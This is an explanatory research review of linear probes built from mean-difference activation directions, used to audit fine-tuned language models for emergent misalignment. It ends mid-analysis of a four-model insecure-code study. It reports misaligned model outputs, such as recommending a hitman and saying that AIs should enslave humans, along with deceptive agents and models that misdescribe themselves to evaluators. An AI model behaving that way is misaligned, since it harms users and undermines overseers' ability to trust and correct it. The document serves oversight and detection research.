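# Mean-difference directions as probes for misaligned behaviour, and how far linear probes can audit fine-tuned language models

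## What problem would a probe solve for someone auditing a fine-tuned model?

A linear probe is a detector that uses the numbers inside a language model rather than its output text, and it takes little compute to run. One of the simplest ways to build one is to average those numbers in two conditions and subtract one average from the other. The result is called a mean-difference direction, and new cases can be measured against it. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used such directions to study models that had picked up harmful behaviour from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Whether the same directions can serve as an audit tool depends a good deal on what the auditor wants to know.

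Suppose a company wants a customer-service assistant. It chooses a freely downloadable model whose behaviour it knows well, and a contractor fine-tunes the model on a few thousand examples. The contractor returns a checkpoint, a file of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at the end of fine-tuning. The company still has the original model but may not have the training examples. Someone must now decide whether to let customers use the new version. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, proposes a probe for this situation after trying one on four small models.

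Reading the training examples would help, if the company has them, but it isn't always enough. In an experiment from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed every sequence containing a number with negative associations, such as 666 or 187. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, though nobody would spot that by reading them.

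An auditor can ask the model questions and grade the answers. This works for common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance that n independent answers are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. When p is one in ten thousand, an auditor who reads a thousand answers has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, the auditor needs around 30,000 answers, and a person or another model has to grade each one. Customers can quickly generate that many. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model can look safe in a small beta test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

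Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a quick test misses. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without using jailbreaks. When judged on one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 answers per request, more than three million in total, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. That figure may be somewhat too high, because a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would produce many false positives across so many answers. But another model, Olmo-3-7B, reached only 17.9% under the same judge, which suggests that most of the increase is real.

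### Emergent misalignment

An auditor often can't tell from the fine-tuning task where to look for problems. The classic evidence is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* article on a finding that the group first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asks for ordinary help and the assistant replies with code that contains a security hole, without mentioning it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests.

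The model also behaved differently on topics unrelated to code. When a user mentioned being bored, it suggested going through the medicine cabinet for expired pills that might make them woozy. When another user had had enough of their husband, it suggested a hitman. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it said that AIs should rule the world and enslave humans. Across eight selected questions, Betley and colleagues counted 20% of its answers as misaligned, against 0% for the original GPT-4o. With the later GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50%, while weaker models barely showed the effect. Broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data is called emergent misalignment.

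*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* gives a working definition of "misaligned" that most later studies copied. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits human values, and separately for coherence. The paper's supplement classes answers with an alignment score below 30 as misaligned and excludes those with a coherence score below 50, so that gibberish isn't counted as misaligned.

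In the study's most telling control, Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but rewrote the users' requests to ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. A model trained on this version showed no similar misalignment, and neither did one trained on secure code. They hypothesise that the model generalises from the intent implied by the examples, which looks malicious when an assistant secretly inserts vulnerabilities into a user's program but not when a teacher has asked for them.

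That control, in which the same code was harmless once explained, has held up only for large models on standard questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version again and got near-zero misalignment on the standard questions. When they wrapped the questions in wording that echoed the training prompts, the rate rose to 7.1%, though it was only 0.3% for GPT-4o. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, saw no benefit from the teaching frame in a 14-billion-parameter open model. With the frame, 4.5 to 8.0% of answers were misaligned, against 1.8 to 5.2% without it. At such low rates, the difference may not mean much.

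The choice of questions matters to an auditor as much as the number of answers. The 20% figure for GPT-4o comes from eight selected questions. Nadaf notes that the rate was 6% on a wider set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Dubiński and colleagues diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. When they trained GPT-4o on a mix that was still 90% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, so a company that ran only this standard test would have passed it. When the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%.

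A broader test can catch misalignment that the usual eight questions miss, but it takes more computation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight open models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions. The paper's own benchmark detected a shift towards discriminatory answers, equal to 18% of the maximum possible worsening. That benchmark has 3,202 test items, with ten answers to each free-form question and two judge models to grade them. Asking the model about itself takes less work but can mislead badly. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) had an insecure-code model choose between two descriptions of AI systems. The model chose the well-behaved one every time, even though it gave a harmful answer to 65% of the paper's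 350 test questions within ten tries.

### What a probe reads

A probe is appealing because it works without any answers from the model. The reason lies in what happens when a language model runs.

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and produces a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. In each run, the text passes through a stack of layers, or transformer blocks. For every token the model keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer reads from that list and adds to it. The model computes the next-token scores directly from the final layer's output.

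An activation is the list of numbers a model holds for one token at one layer. The model Nadaf studied has 48 layers, and each activation contains 5,120 numbers, so a 20-token prompt produces 960 activations, or nearly five million numbers, before the model writes a word. Each activation can be thought of as a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions. A direction in that space is another list of 5,120 numbers.

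A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the products: score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀h₅₁₂₀. The sum measures how far the activation lies along the direction w. If it exceeds a threshold, the probe raises a flag. The mean-difference method is one way of choosing w. According to Syed, a probe needs one pass of the model per prompt, one such sum and one comparison. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of tool to the "check engine" light in a car.

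Contractors often fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the base model (the model before fine-tuning) and trains a small set of added weights, called the adapter. For a 2,000 by 2,000 grid of base weights, LoRA at rank 16 trains two smaller grids, 2,000 by 16 and 16 by 2,000, and adds their product to the original. It therefore trains 64,000 numbers instead of four million. QLoRA does the same but stores the base model at lower precision to save memory. An auditor who has the adapter as a separate file can run the same prompt with and without it and compare the activations at each position. A probe fitted and used on one base model and its fine-tuned versions is called a within-model probe.

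### How to tell whether a detector is any good

A detector can flag something harmless (a false positive) or miss something harmful (a false negative). Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The tolerable false positive rate depends on how rare the fault is. If 10 of 1,000 checkpoints are harmful, a detector that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest produces about 20 false positives, twice the number of true positives.

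Researchers often report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. But a user has to pick a threshold, and a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positive cases when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of AI agents that deceive under pressure, a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

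Studies of mean-difference directions tend to report two other numbers. Separability is the share of activations that a threshold along the direction sorts into the correct group. With two groups of equal size, guessing would get about 50% right. Effect size, or Cohen's d, is the gap between the two group averages along the direction, divided by the spread within the groups. A large effect size means the groups hardly overlap, but you can't tell from it alone whether the gap is wide or the spread is very small.

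None of these measures shows that the model uses the direction for anything. To test that, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction, shifting every activation by the same amount. Angell and colleagues steered models towards harm so that harmful answers came up often enough to count. After correcting for the steering, they could estimate the original model's rate of harmful answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Projecting out instead measures how far each activation lies along the direction and removes exactly that much. Nadaf projected a small set of directions out of a model throughout its fine-tuning. Afterwards, 0.0% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the intervention, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task.

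### Changed, changed for the worse, or giving a harmful answer

The word "detect" covers three different tasks in this literature, and a probe can be excellent at one of them and useless at another.

The easiest problem is detecting that somebody has changed the model. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) ran base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of such text and subtracted one model's activations from the other's on the first five tokens. The differences revealed the topic of the training, whether that was risky financial advice, false facts about baking cakes, or a word-guessing game. The traces appeared in harmless models as well as harmful ones. Detecting a change is of little use to the company in the example, since it ordered the change itself.

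An auditor wants to know whether fine-tuning changed the model for the worse. The best comparison is a matched benign control, which is a second model trained on the same prompts with the same settings, but with harmless answers. Domingues and colleagues built such controls for twelve of their thirteen datasets, and the controls scored near zero on their measure of misbehaviour. Before an auditor can call a probe a detector of misalignment, it has to fire on the harmful fine-tune but not on the matched control.

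Judging a particular answer is a separate task. Even the GPT-4o that recommended hitmen gave acceptable answers about 80% of the time on the eight questions, so a monitor for live conversations has to separate good answers from bad ones produced by a single model with fixed weights. Boxo and colleagues studied a version of this problem, detecting deceptive answers. Their probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70 to 80% accuracy above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on models trained to reason step by step. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that a linear classifier could identify harmful answers from a fine-tuned model's activations and also did well on other fine-tuned models.

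How an auditor fits a probe determines which of these tasks the probe provides evidence for. An auditor might run the same prompts through the base model and its fine-tuned version, and label each activation only by whether the adapter was on. The resulting probe could classify every activation correctly and still fail to distinguish a harmful adapter from a harmless one, or the model's bad answers from its good ones.

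## How is a mean-difference direction computed, and why can it separate two sets of activations so well?

To compute a mean-difference direction, researchers average the activations in each of two groups and subtract one average from the other. The statistician Ronald Fisher published the best-known refinement of this idea in 1936, long before language models. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of neural networks, took it up while looking for signs that a model treats a statement as true. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) averaged the activations of LLaMA-2 models over true statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", did the same for false ones, and subtracted. They called the result a mass-mean probe. Work on misaligned behaviour uses the same calculation on different groups.

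### The recipe

1. Choose a set of prompts and two conditions to compare, A and B.
2. Run the prompts in both conditions. Save one activation per prompt, always from the same layer and the same position in the text.
3. Average the activations in each condition, entry by entry. Call the averages μA and μB.
4. Subtract one from the other: v = μB − μA.
5. Score any activation h by projecting it onto v, which means using the entries of v as the probe's weights. The score is written v·h.
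6. Put the threshold halfway between the scores of the two averages, and assign everything above it to group B.

Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands, with averages of (0, 0) for group A and (1, 3) for group B. Then v = (1, 3). The two averages score 0 and 10, so the threshold is 5. An activation of (2, 2) scores 2 + 6 = 8 and goes into group B.

The raw score has no natural unit. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, rescales it to 2v·(h − m)/(v·v), where m is the midpoint between the averages. The averages then score −1 and 1 and the threshold is 0, so the score shows how far an activation lies towards either group.

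The choice of position in step 2 affects what the direction can capture. Syed uses the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so the activation can't reflect the wording of an answer. Other researchers average over the answer's tokens, which does include its wording. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering in short-answer writing and marking, computed versions from the prompt average, the response average and the last prompt token alone, and used the response average in its experiments.

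Researchers also choose the layer in different ways. *Persona Matters* fixed it in advance at about half the model's depth. Syed computed a direction at every layer and kept the one with the highest separability. The best score among some twenty layers is usually partly due to luck, so the reported score will be a little too high unless the researcher tests the chosen layer on fresh prompts.

Braun tested how quickly the direction stabilises as the number of prompts grows, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. With 100 pairs of activations, the direction had a similarity above 0.9 to one computed from 500 pairs on most question sets, and with 150 pairs it was above 0.95. These similarities are somewhat inflated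 because Braun drew the smaller samples from the same 500 pairs. A stable direction can also depend on the prompt format. Braun tried seven formats for the same behaviours, and they produced clearly different directions.

### Three comparisons that share a name

Subtracting one condition's average activation from the other's removes what the two conditions share and keeps every average difference between them. Papers often label the conditions "aligned" and "misaligned", but they use those labels for at least three quite different comparisons.

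Syed runs a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same 115 prompts and labels every activation from the fine-tuned version "misaligned", even for prompts to which that model would have replied normally. The mean-difference direction therefore contains the average effect of fine-tuning at that position, including any changes in tone, format or topic as well as any shift towards misaligned behaviour.

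Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compare activations on harmful and harmless answers within the same fine-tuned model. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. For each of 50 prompts, they took one misaligned and one aligned answer, both written by the medical model, and ran them through all three models. They averaged the activations over each answer, so that long answers wouldn't count for more than short ones, and took the difference between the misaligned and aligned means. Both sets of activations come from the same weights, so the mere presence of an adapter can't produce the difference. But the answers use different words, and Haseeb and Tahir warn that the direction may also encode content or style. They use it to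 trace which parts of the model push towards it, rather than as a direct measure of misalignment.

A third approach needs no fine-tuned model. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model write a response under a neutral system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). The model then processed that response twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after one describing a cautious speaker. The response tokens were identical in both runs, so the runs differed only in how the system prompt described the speaker. *Persona Matters* also uses opposed system prompts but lets the model write a new response under each, so its directions reflect differences in both the described speaker and the response text.

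For each of four unrelated domains, including code, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured the most variation in the differences, rather than a single average. These sets of directions overlapped far more across domains than random sets would (0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 by chance). Nadaf then built a comparison set by varying style instead of recklessness. About 82% of the shared reckless-versus-cautious structure lay outside the shared style structure, so style accounts for some, but not most, of what this contrast picks up.

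These comparisons can overlap, but they aren't interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir checked whether fine-tuning moves a model towards their answer-based direction before it begins to answer. At layer 23 of 36, the cosine similarity between the activation at the last prompt token and the direction rose by 0.073 to 0.087 on average, and it rose for all ten test prompts in each of the three models. Fine-tuning therefore shifted the activations towards that direction, but a base-versus-adapter direction would contain the entire shift, and these figures don't show how much of it was in other directions.

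### Many small shifts add up

For any two groups, how well they separate depends on the effect size d, which is the gap between their means divided by their spread. If both groups are bell-shaped with the same spread, a threshold midway between the means sorts about 69% of activations correctly when d is 1, 84% when it is 2, and 98% when it is 4.

In a high-dimensional space, many small shifts can add up to a large effect size. Suppose a small model's activations have 1,536 entries, and fine-tuning shifts each entry by 0.13 standard deviations. A threshold on any single entry would classify about 53% of activations correctly, barely better than chance. Projecting onto v adds up all the shifts. It also adds up the random variation, but if the entries vary independently, that variation partly cancels. The ratio of the gap to the spread is then √1,536, or about 39, times larger than for a single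 entry. That gives d = 0.13 × 39 ≈ 5.1 and an accuracy of about 99.5%.

This matters most when someone compares a base model with its adapter. If fine-tuning adds roughly the same shift to the activation for every prompt, and that shift is large compared with the ordinary variation between prompts, the two groups will separate almost perfectly. This happens whether the shift is related to malice or to a tendency to write short sentences.

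### When the spread is uneven

The formula for v uses only the two averages and ignores the spread within each group, so v can separate the groups poorly. In the earlier example with averages of (0, 0) and (1, 3), suppose that the two entries vary independently and that, in both groups, the first has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the second a standard deviation of 3.

The first entry separates the two sets far better than the second, because its averages are five standard deviations apart and the second entry's are only one. Yet v = (1, 3) gives the second entry three times the weight. Along v, the gap is 1² + 3² = 10 and the spread is √(1² × 0.2² + 3² × 3²) ≈ 9.0. The effect size is therefore about 1.1, and the midpoint threshold classifies about 71% of activations correctly.

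Fisher's linear discriminant corrects for this. When the entries vary independently, it divides each entry of v by that entry's variance (the standard deviation squared). Here the weights become w = (1/0.04, 3/9), or about (25, 0.33). Along w, the same activations have a gap of 26 and a spread of √26 ≈ 5.1, so d is about 5.1 and the accuracy is about 99.5%.

For example, the activation (0.9, −1) almost certainly belongs to group B, because its first entry is half a standard deviation from B's average and 4.5 standard deviations from A's. Its score along v is 0.9 − 3 = −2.1, below the threshold of 5, which puts it in A. Its score along w is about 22, above the threshold of 13, which puts it in B.

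In general, the entries also vary together, and Fisher's direction is w = Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the within-group covariance matrix. This matrix records how much each entry varies and how each pair of entries varies together. If both groups have bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same Σ, no rule of any kind can separate them better than one based on this direction, as *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) notes.

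The plain direction v is as good as w for every possible pair of averages only if the spread is the same in all directions. For one particular v, the requirement is looser. A lemma in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) shows that v and w point the same way if and only if v is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying v by Σ changes its length but not its direction. This means v must lie along one of the cloud's own axes. If the averages had been (0, 0) and (0, 3), v would have met this condition despite the uneven spread. But the difference between the averages of two groups of real activations need not lie along one of these axes.

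Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, show how much the covariance correction can matter in a real model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a system prompt and a user message with conflicting instructions, such as to reply in JSON (a data format) and to reply in plain prose. They then used the activation at the last prompt token to predict which instruction the model would follow. At their best layers, the plain mean difference reached 81% balanced accuracy, the covariance-corrected version 97%, and logistic regression 92%. Those layers differed between methods, so the comparison isn't exact.

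The 81% is barely above the 80% reached by a classifier that used no activations, only the type of conflict, the style of the prompts and which side had which instruction. The plain and corrected directions were also almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.022 across layers, compared with about 0.012 for two random directions in a space of that size.

### Too many dimensions to measure

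An auditor might use the plain version because Σ is hard to estimate. For activations with 1,536 entries, Σ contains nearly 1.2 million distinct numbers, while 115 prompts in two conditions provide only 230 activations. *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (2025) explains that the estimated matrix is singular when there are fewer samples than dimensions. A singular matrix has no inverse, so the formula for w can't be used as it stands.

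The usual remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimated Σ with a simple matrix that has equal spread in every direction. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) applies it in a classifier that uses a model's activations to distinguish human writing from the model's own. When there is too little data to learn anything about the spread, the blend can go all the way to the simple matrix, and Fisher's direction then becomes v, the plain mean difference.

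Logistic regression, the most common way to train a linear probe, adjusts the probe's weights to give the labelled examples the highest possible probability of being in their correct groups, without estimating Σ. Marks and Tegmark prove that it finds Fisher's direction given unlimited data and groups with the same covariance. With limited data the two directions can differ, and logistic regression can do better when the groups aren't bell-shaped.

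Marks and Tegmark argue for plain averages because logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents truth. Suppose an unrelated feature has its own direction, not perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression will tilt its weights away from the truth direction to reduce interference from that feature. The tilt helps it classify more data of the same kind, but the weights no longer point along the truth direction. The difference between the average activations for true and false statements still points along it, provided that the unrelated feature is equally common in both sets.

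They applied the covariance correction when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements, and used plain v otherwise. The mean-difference probe did about as well on average as the other probes on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, but worse on the 7-billion-parameter model. A later study of true and false statements, *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), tested its probes on statements they hadn't been fitted on. Logistic regression and a related method were the most accurate, and the accuracy of the mean difference was only "reasonable".

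### How noise can score 99.5%

Because v is computed from the data, it also reflects chance differences between the two sets of activations. Testing v on those same activations can therefore give a very high score even when there is no underlying difference between the sets.

Suppose two groups of 115 activations are drawn from the same distribution, with 1,536 independent entries that each have a standard deviation of 1. The true means are identical, but the measured means will differ by chance on each entry, with a variance of 2/115. Over 1,536 entries, these differences add up to a gap of about √(2 × 1,536/115) ≈ 5.2. The spread along v is still about 1, so d is about 5.2. The midpoint threshold therefore sorts about 99.5% of these activations correctly, but only 50% of new ones.

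In the earlier model, by contrast, every entry really had shifted by 0.13 standard deviations. A direction estimated from 115 activations per group would contain about as much noise as signal, but it would still sort about 96% of new activations correctly. The real shift and the pure noise both give scores above 99% on the fitting data, so we need new data to distinguish them.

Logistic regression is no less prone to overfitting here, because with 230 points in 1,536 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate the groups perfectly, whatever their labels.

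Real activations differ from this imaginary data in two ways that reduce the problem. One is that a few directions account for much of their variation. The accidental gap then depends on the effective number of dimensions, which is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. If one direction has ten times the spread of each of the others, 1,536 dimensions count as only about 232. With 20 effective dimensions, the gap is about √(2 × 20/115) ≈ 0.6 spreads, and accuracy on pure noise falls to about 62%.

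The other is that the same prompts often appear in both conditions. In Syed's comparison, anything specific to a prompt therefore appears in both activations and cancels in the subtraction. An adapter that did nothing would give a direction of exactly zero. If it instead changed each activation at random, with no consistent pattern and a tenth of the spread between prompts, accuracy on the fitting data would be only about 57%, even with 1,536 equal dimensions.

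The 99.5% calculation is therefore a poor explanation for high scores in paired designs, including the 99.6% that Syed reports for all four models. Syed computed and scored each direction on the same 115 prompts, so the 99.6% doesn't measure how well the direction would sort new prompts. An auditor can fix this by computing v on some of the prompts and measuring accuracy on the rest, keeping both versions of each prompt on the same side of the split. The auditor should also choose the layer from only the prompts used to compute v.

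A held-out test can rule out fitting to noise, but the direction may still rely on a shortcut such as vocabulary or prompt length. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) used 400 prompts to separate reasoning problems from factual questions in a model with 600 million parameters. The mean difference at its best layer sorted 99.75% of held-out prompts correctly, the same as a full probe with 1,024 trained weights. With random labels the probe fell to 49%, so the result wasn't an accident of fitting. But a simple classifier given only the words of the prompts reached 96%, so most of the separation in the activations could have come from vocabulary. In an earlier version of the dataset, prompt length alone gave about 96.5%, because the reasoning problems were longer. That figure fell to 65% after Nabi matched the lengths more closely.

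### Averages against trained probes on new data

Held-out tests also allow a fair comparison between the plain mean difference and more elaborate probes. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for detecting and steering concepts inside language models, provides the broadest comparison. Wu, Arora and colleagues had another model write texts with and without each of 500 concepts, and gave each method 144 training examples per concept. The test set included deliberately difficult cases, in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

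The mean difference had an average AUROC of 0.942 over four layers in two Gemma models, and a trained linear probe had 0.940. The gap wasn't statistically significant, and which method scored higher depended on the layer. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the mean difference scored 0.022 higher than the probe at layer 20 and 0.021 lower at layer 31. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, which suggests that many of the concepts were easy to spot from vocabulary.

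Wu and colleagues also ran a test in which only about 1% of the texts contained the concepts, as might happen in real use. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms. The mean difference's F1 dropped from above 0.9 to between 0.71 and 0.79, depending on the model and layer. Trained probes also scored lower, and the ranking of the methods changed little.

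Mean-difference directions and trained boundaries tied on concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but they may not tie on safety. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) compared the two at detecting harmful prompts, using seven benchmarks and nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took the activation at the last token in every layer. One detector scored each layer with a mean-difference direction and the other with a trained boundary. Both then combined the scores across layers.

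When training and test prompts came from the same benchmarks, the trained boundaries did clearly better than the mean difference, with an AUROC of 0.954 against 0.911. The gap was wider when both methods were set to wrongly flag 5% of safe prompts. At that setting, the trained boundaries caught 75% of harmful prompts and the mean difference caught 57%.

Sim and Park then trained the detectors on six benchmarks and tested them on the seventh, repeating this for each benchmark. The advantage disappeared, and both averaged 0.889, but their scores on some benchmarks differed widely. The mean difference scored higher on ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages (0.877 to 0.799), and lower on WildJailbreak, which includes attempts to trick models (0.920 to 0.965).

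They traced the change to how much of each method's separation carried over from the training prompts to the held-out benchmark, focusing on three benchmarks they had marked as hard before comparing any methods. On the training prompts, the trained boundaries separated safe from harmful by 2.8 spreads, and the mean difference separated them by 1.1. On the held-out benchmark, the figures were 0.85 and 0.95. The trained boundaries kept about 31% of their separation, and the mean difference kept about 92%.

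A mean-difference direction is likely to be more stable across datasets than a trained boundary. Training adjusts thousands of weights, which can fit regularities in its particular mix of prompts, and many of those regularities won't hold elsewhere. Taking the difference between two averages leaves much less room for this kind of overfitting. An auditor who fits a probe on a fine-tune with known problems and applies it to an unfamiliar one faces a similar change in the data, so stability may matter more than a high score on familiar prompts.

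The advantage is still modest, and Sim and Park measured it on harmful prompts, not on models that fine-tuning had made worse. On the three hard benchmarks, a detector based only on an activation's distances to the two group averages had an AUROC of 0.837, against 0.825 for one based on trained boundaries. With false alarms on 5% of safe prompts, it caught 37.5% of the harmful ones, compared with 33.8% for the trained version.

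## What did the test on four insecure-code models show?

In June 2026, Syed published an experiment on four small open models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters each: Qwen2.5-1.5B from Alibaba, Gemma-2-2B from Google, Llama-3.2-1B from Meta and Ministral-3-3B from Mistral. Syed fine-tuned all four using QLoRA at rank 16, with one pass through about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training of this kind had made GPT-4o broadly misaligned.

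Syed then ran 115 prompts through each base model and its fine-tuned version, and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. Syed also counted how often the models replied with code that nobody had asked for, which the paper calls code spillover.

### How often the models wrote unrequested code

Each base model wrote unrequested code in reply to 4 of the 115 prompts. After fine-tuning, the count rose to 76 for Qwen, 72 for Llama, 50 for Ministral and 43 for Gemma (37% to 66% of prompts). The prompts fell into eight categories, one of which consisted of the eight questions Betley and colleagues used on GPT-4o.

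| Prompt category | Prompts | Qwen | Llama | Ministral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betley's eight questions | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Power seeking | 15 | 15 | 13 | 10 | 9 |
| Deception | 15 | 13 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| Manipulation | 17 | 14 | 13 | 11 | 6 |
| Sycophancy | 15 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Harmless questions | 15 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Coding | 15 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Neutral reasoning | 15 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
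| All | 115 | 76 | 72 | 50 | 43 |

Spillover was most common on prompts about power seeking, deception and manipulation, where 70% of the four fine-tuned models' replies contained unrequested code. The figure for harmless questions and neutral reasoning problems was 44%, which is still high for prompts unrelated to harm or programming. One possible reason for the difference is that the training linked code with bad intentions. The prompts may also differ in form, since a model can easily write the steps of a plan as a program, but would normally answer a factual question with a sentence.

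The coding prompts had some of the lowest counts of unrequested code, because code is a normal reply to many coding questions.

These counts vary from run to run. When Syed ran the fine-tuned models again as a baseline for a later experiment, Qwen's count was 70, Llama's 83, Ministral's 55 and Gemma's 49. This time Llama's count was higher than Qwen's, so the order of those two means little. Gemma had the lowest count both times, but the gap between Gemma and Ministral was small enough to be chance.

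Syed also tried 12 prompts on other tasks, which had not been used to compute the directions. The base models wrote no unrequested code. The fine-tuned Qwen wrote some on 9 of the prompts, Llama on 7, Gemma on 5 and Ministral on 3. The behaviour therefore wasn't confined to the original 115 prompts, but 12 prompts are too few to estimate a rate. Ministral's 3 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

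An auditor could find a fault this common without a probe. Even with Gemma, reading ten replies to randomly chosen prompts from the set would give an auditor about a 99% chance of seeing unrequested code. The study therefore didn't test a probe on the rare faults that are hardest to find by reading answers.

### Unrequested code is not the same as harm

A customer-service assistant that answers a question about refunds with a Python function is malfunctioning, and a company would want to know, but the reply doesn't hurt anyone. The answers that made emergent misalignment famous were quite different. GPT-4o used ordinary prose when it suggested a hitman, so a count of unrequested code would have missed that answer.

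The usual way of measuring emergent misalignment excludes the replies that Syed counts. Dubiński and colleagues published the full instructions for their judge model, which can reply "CODE" instead of giving a score when an answer is Python code unrelated to the question. The instructions include the line, "Our models sometimes do this." The researchers drop those answers before calculating the misalignment rate. Similarly, when models trained on poisonous fish recipes answered general questions with a recipe, they removed those answers so that they wouldn't inflate the rate. On this view, repeating the format of the training data in the wrong place does not show that a model is broadly misaligned.

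Some evidence suggests that spillover is mainly a sign that a model has learned the coding task well. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the same kind of data, with LoRA ranks from 2 to 512. Models that had learned the insecure-code task better also tended to answer general questions with code snippets more often. The judge usually rated those answers as less coherent, so the standard coherence filter would remove many of them. Only about 2% of answers counted as misaligned.

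Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, gave harmful requests to models fine-tuned on insecure code. Separate judges scored the harm in each reply and the amount of unnecessary programming content, from 0 to 100. When asked for fake reviews of a phone repair shop, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model replied with a few lines of Python for displaying a web page. The code was insecure because it switched off a standard protection against malicious scripts. The reply scored 100 for code and 0 for harm. When asked for a false story about a politician, the same model wrote the story but put it inside a Python program. That reply scored almost 100 for code and the maximum for harm.

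Syed's measure would treat these two replies alike and would miss harmful replies without code, which can be the majority. Cao and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model gave coherent, harmful replies to 21.7% of the requests in one benchmark after insecure-code training. Those replies had an average code score of only 5.9, compared with 40.3 for the 27-billion-parameter model's harmful replies. The amount of code in harmful replies therefore varies too much between models for spillover to be even a rough proxy for harm.

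Counting code is practical because code is fairly easy to identify, whereas a judge's ratings of human values can be unreliable in ways that matter at low rates. Nadaf found that the judge in that study used only about ten different alignment scores, so with a cutoff at 30, the misalignment rate mostly reflected how often the judge gave one particular score. Small models also give few misaligned answers, so a study of 115 replies per model might have had almost none to analyse. Syed found a large, easily visible change in behaviour by measuring spillover. This is a reasonable measure of whether narrow training has affected unrelated conversations, but it doesn't measure the rate of harmful answers.

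### What the probe separated

At the final layer, where the separation was highest, the mean-difference direction sorted 99.6% of activations into the correct group in all four models.

Running 115 prompts through two versions of the model gave 230 activations, so 99.6% means that 229 were classified correctly and one was not. It would be surprising for exactly one activation to be misclassified in each of four models. The effect sizes suggest another explanation, because they were all far larger than near-perfect sorting requires, at 614.4 for Gemma, 95.5 for Qwen, 24.0 for Ministral and 18.6 for Llama.

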